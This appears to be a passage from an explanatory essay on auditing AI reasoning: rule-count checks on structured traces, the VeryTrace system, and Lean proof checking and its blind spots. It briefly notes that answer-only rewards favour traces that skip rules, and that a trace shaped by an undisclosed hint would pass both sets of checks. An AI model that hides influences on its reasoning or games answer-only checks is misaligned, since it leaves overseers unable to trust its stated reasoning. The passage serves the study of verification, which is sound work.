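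Ospanov and colleagues had more success when they had the model write an argument for every grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which was strongest. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The model's usual method gave an average of 5.25 points to another proof, which was built on a wrongly defined graph. In its argument for a grade of 0, the model wrote that applying a theorem to that graph proved nothing, and the new method chose 0, as the experts had.

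### Can a program find a skipped rule?

A program can't easily tell from ordinary prose which rules a model has applied. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, avoided this problem by training a small model to write traces in a fixed format that resembles Python code. Each step has a name, inputs and an output. The code doesn't run, but a program can search it. In a format like this, the trace with the forgotten surcharge might be:

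```
list_rules(question) -> ["first bag", "second bag", "overweight bag"]
apply_rule("first bag") -> 40
apply_rule("second bag") -> 45
add_fees([40, 45]) -> 85
```

The program counts three rules on the list and two `apply_rule` steps, so it reports that the model skipped a rule. This check requires no knowledge of baggage and doesn't depend on how persuasive the trace is.

Leng and colleagues used this check on medical scores that doctors calculate by applying a list of rules to a patient's notes. In 14.0% of traces, the number of rules evaluated didn't match the number listed. Only 21% of those traces had the right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed.

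The check therefore finds traces worth a closer look, but passing it is weak evidence that a trace is sound. More than half of the traces that passed had a wrong answer, because a model can evaluate every rule and get some of them wrong. The researchers also wrote the checks by hand for each task, after studying examples.

Sometimes skipping a rule doesn't change the answer. Leng and colleagues point out that developers who reward a model only for right answers will also reward traces that skip a rule but still reach the right answer. Counting the rules could prevent this.

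The main weakness is that the model writes the list, so the program can detect a skipped rule only if the model listed it. If the model had listed only the first and second bags, the program would have found two rules and two steps, and the $85 trace would have passed.

#### Taking the rules from the question

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having a model extract the facts and constraints from the question before it sees the trace. If the model saw the trace first, it might leave out a constraint that the trace violates, to make its list consistent with the trace. For the baggage question, the model should record that one bag is overweight and that the total has to include the surcharge.

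A model then translates the trace into a formal language in which every step lists its premises. VeryTrace divides the checking as follows:

- A program checks that each step relies only on the question or on earlier steps. It also redoes the calculations, tests any constraint that it can compute, and compares the conclusion with the goal.
- A model judges what the program can't compute, such as a constraint in ordinary language or an inference that depends on common sense.

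If the extracted constraints include the surcharge, the program can reject a total of $85 by arithmetic alone. But a model would have to judge a claim such as "choking counts as an external cause of death", from the insurance case described earlier, so VeryTrace could make the same mistakes on such claims as any other model grader.

Translating a trace into a formal version could also hide an omission. The translating model has to give each step its premises, and it might add one that the trace never mentioned. The model that extracts the constraints could also miss a rule, so an auditor would still want a person to check the list. The person can do this once per question and reuse the list for every trace that answers it.

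When VeryTrace finds a fault, it prompts the original model to correct the step that failed. Zhong and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships. The improvement shows that the feedback is useful, but not what share of omissions the system finds.

Neither method can reveal an undisclosed influence. The hinted derivation of $185 lists every rule, applies each one correctly and has the right total, so it would pass both sets of checks.

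### Why Lean rejects gaps

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Each step must follow by fixed rules of logic from axioms, definitions, stated assumptions or theorems that Lean has already checked. A small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof. It makes no exceptions for obvious steps or standard arguments, so if part of the argument is missing, the theorem stays unproved.

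Authors don't have to write every line of a proof themselves, because Lean has tools called tactics that search for routine arguments. If someone claims that $40, $45 and $100 add up to $185, a tactic can do the addition and pass the result to the kernel. The software fills small gaps this way, and larger ones remain until somebody supplies the argument, so nobody has to decide how large a gap an expert reader would tolerate.

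Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave part of a proof for later. It produces a warning, and a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on also reveals it. The same command shows any axioms the author added, which could also hide a gap.

Lean rejects both gaps and errors, but a rejection doesn't always show which one is present. If an author can't prove a claim in Lean, the claim may be false, or it may be true and need a better argument. Lean would have rejected the claim about rectangles and strips, but someone would still have had to find the counterexample to show that the claim was false.

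#### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches what they meant. If someone defines the bill as the sum of the fees for the first and second bags, leaving out the surcharge, Lean will accept a proof that the bill is $85. If the definition includes the surcharge, Lean will accept only a proof that the bill is $185. An omission can therefore move from the proof into the definition, where Lean's kernel can't detect it.

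The same thing can happen in mathematics. If a formal version of the olympiad problem about digits in base 2n covered only some large odd n instead of all of them, it would be much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

Lean's conventions can also mislead people. Its subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the true result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula that looks right may therefore mean something else in Lean. A reviewer has to know these conventions and read the definitions as well as the final theorem.

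This is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but somebody has to write the formal version first. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation from ordinary mathematical writing brittle and extremely challenging, and gave that as a reason to work on model graders instead. AI systems have since become far better at this translation.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check.

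Lean would catch a sign error in the steps of a proof, but not one in the statement of the theorem if the formal version could still be proved. For the roughly 325 manuscripts with code, readers can accept the formal proofs and concentrate on whether the formal theorems match the manuscripts' claims.

They also can't assume that the written proof matches the formal one. The written proof might skip a step or contain a false line even when the formal proof is correct. The theorem would still be true, but the written proof would be incomplete or incorrect by the repair test. The OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues checked had mistakes of this kind.

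People or model graders have to read the whole argument in each of the other 400 or so manuscripts. People would need about 1,000 hours at the pace of Hard2Verify's annotators and reviewers, and research papers are usually longer and harder to check than olympiad solutions.
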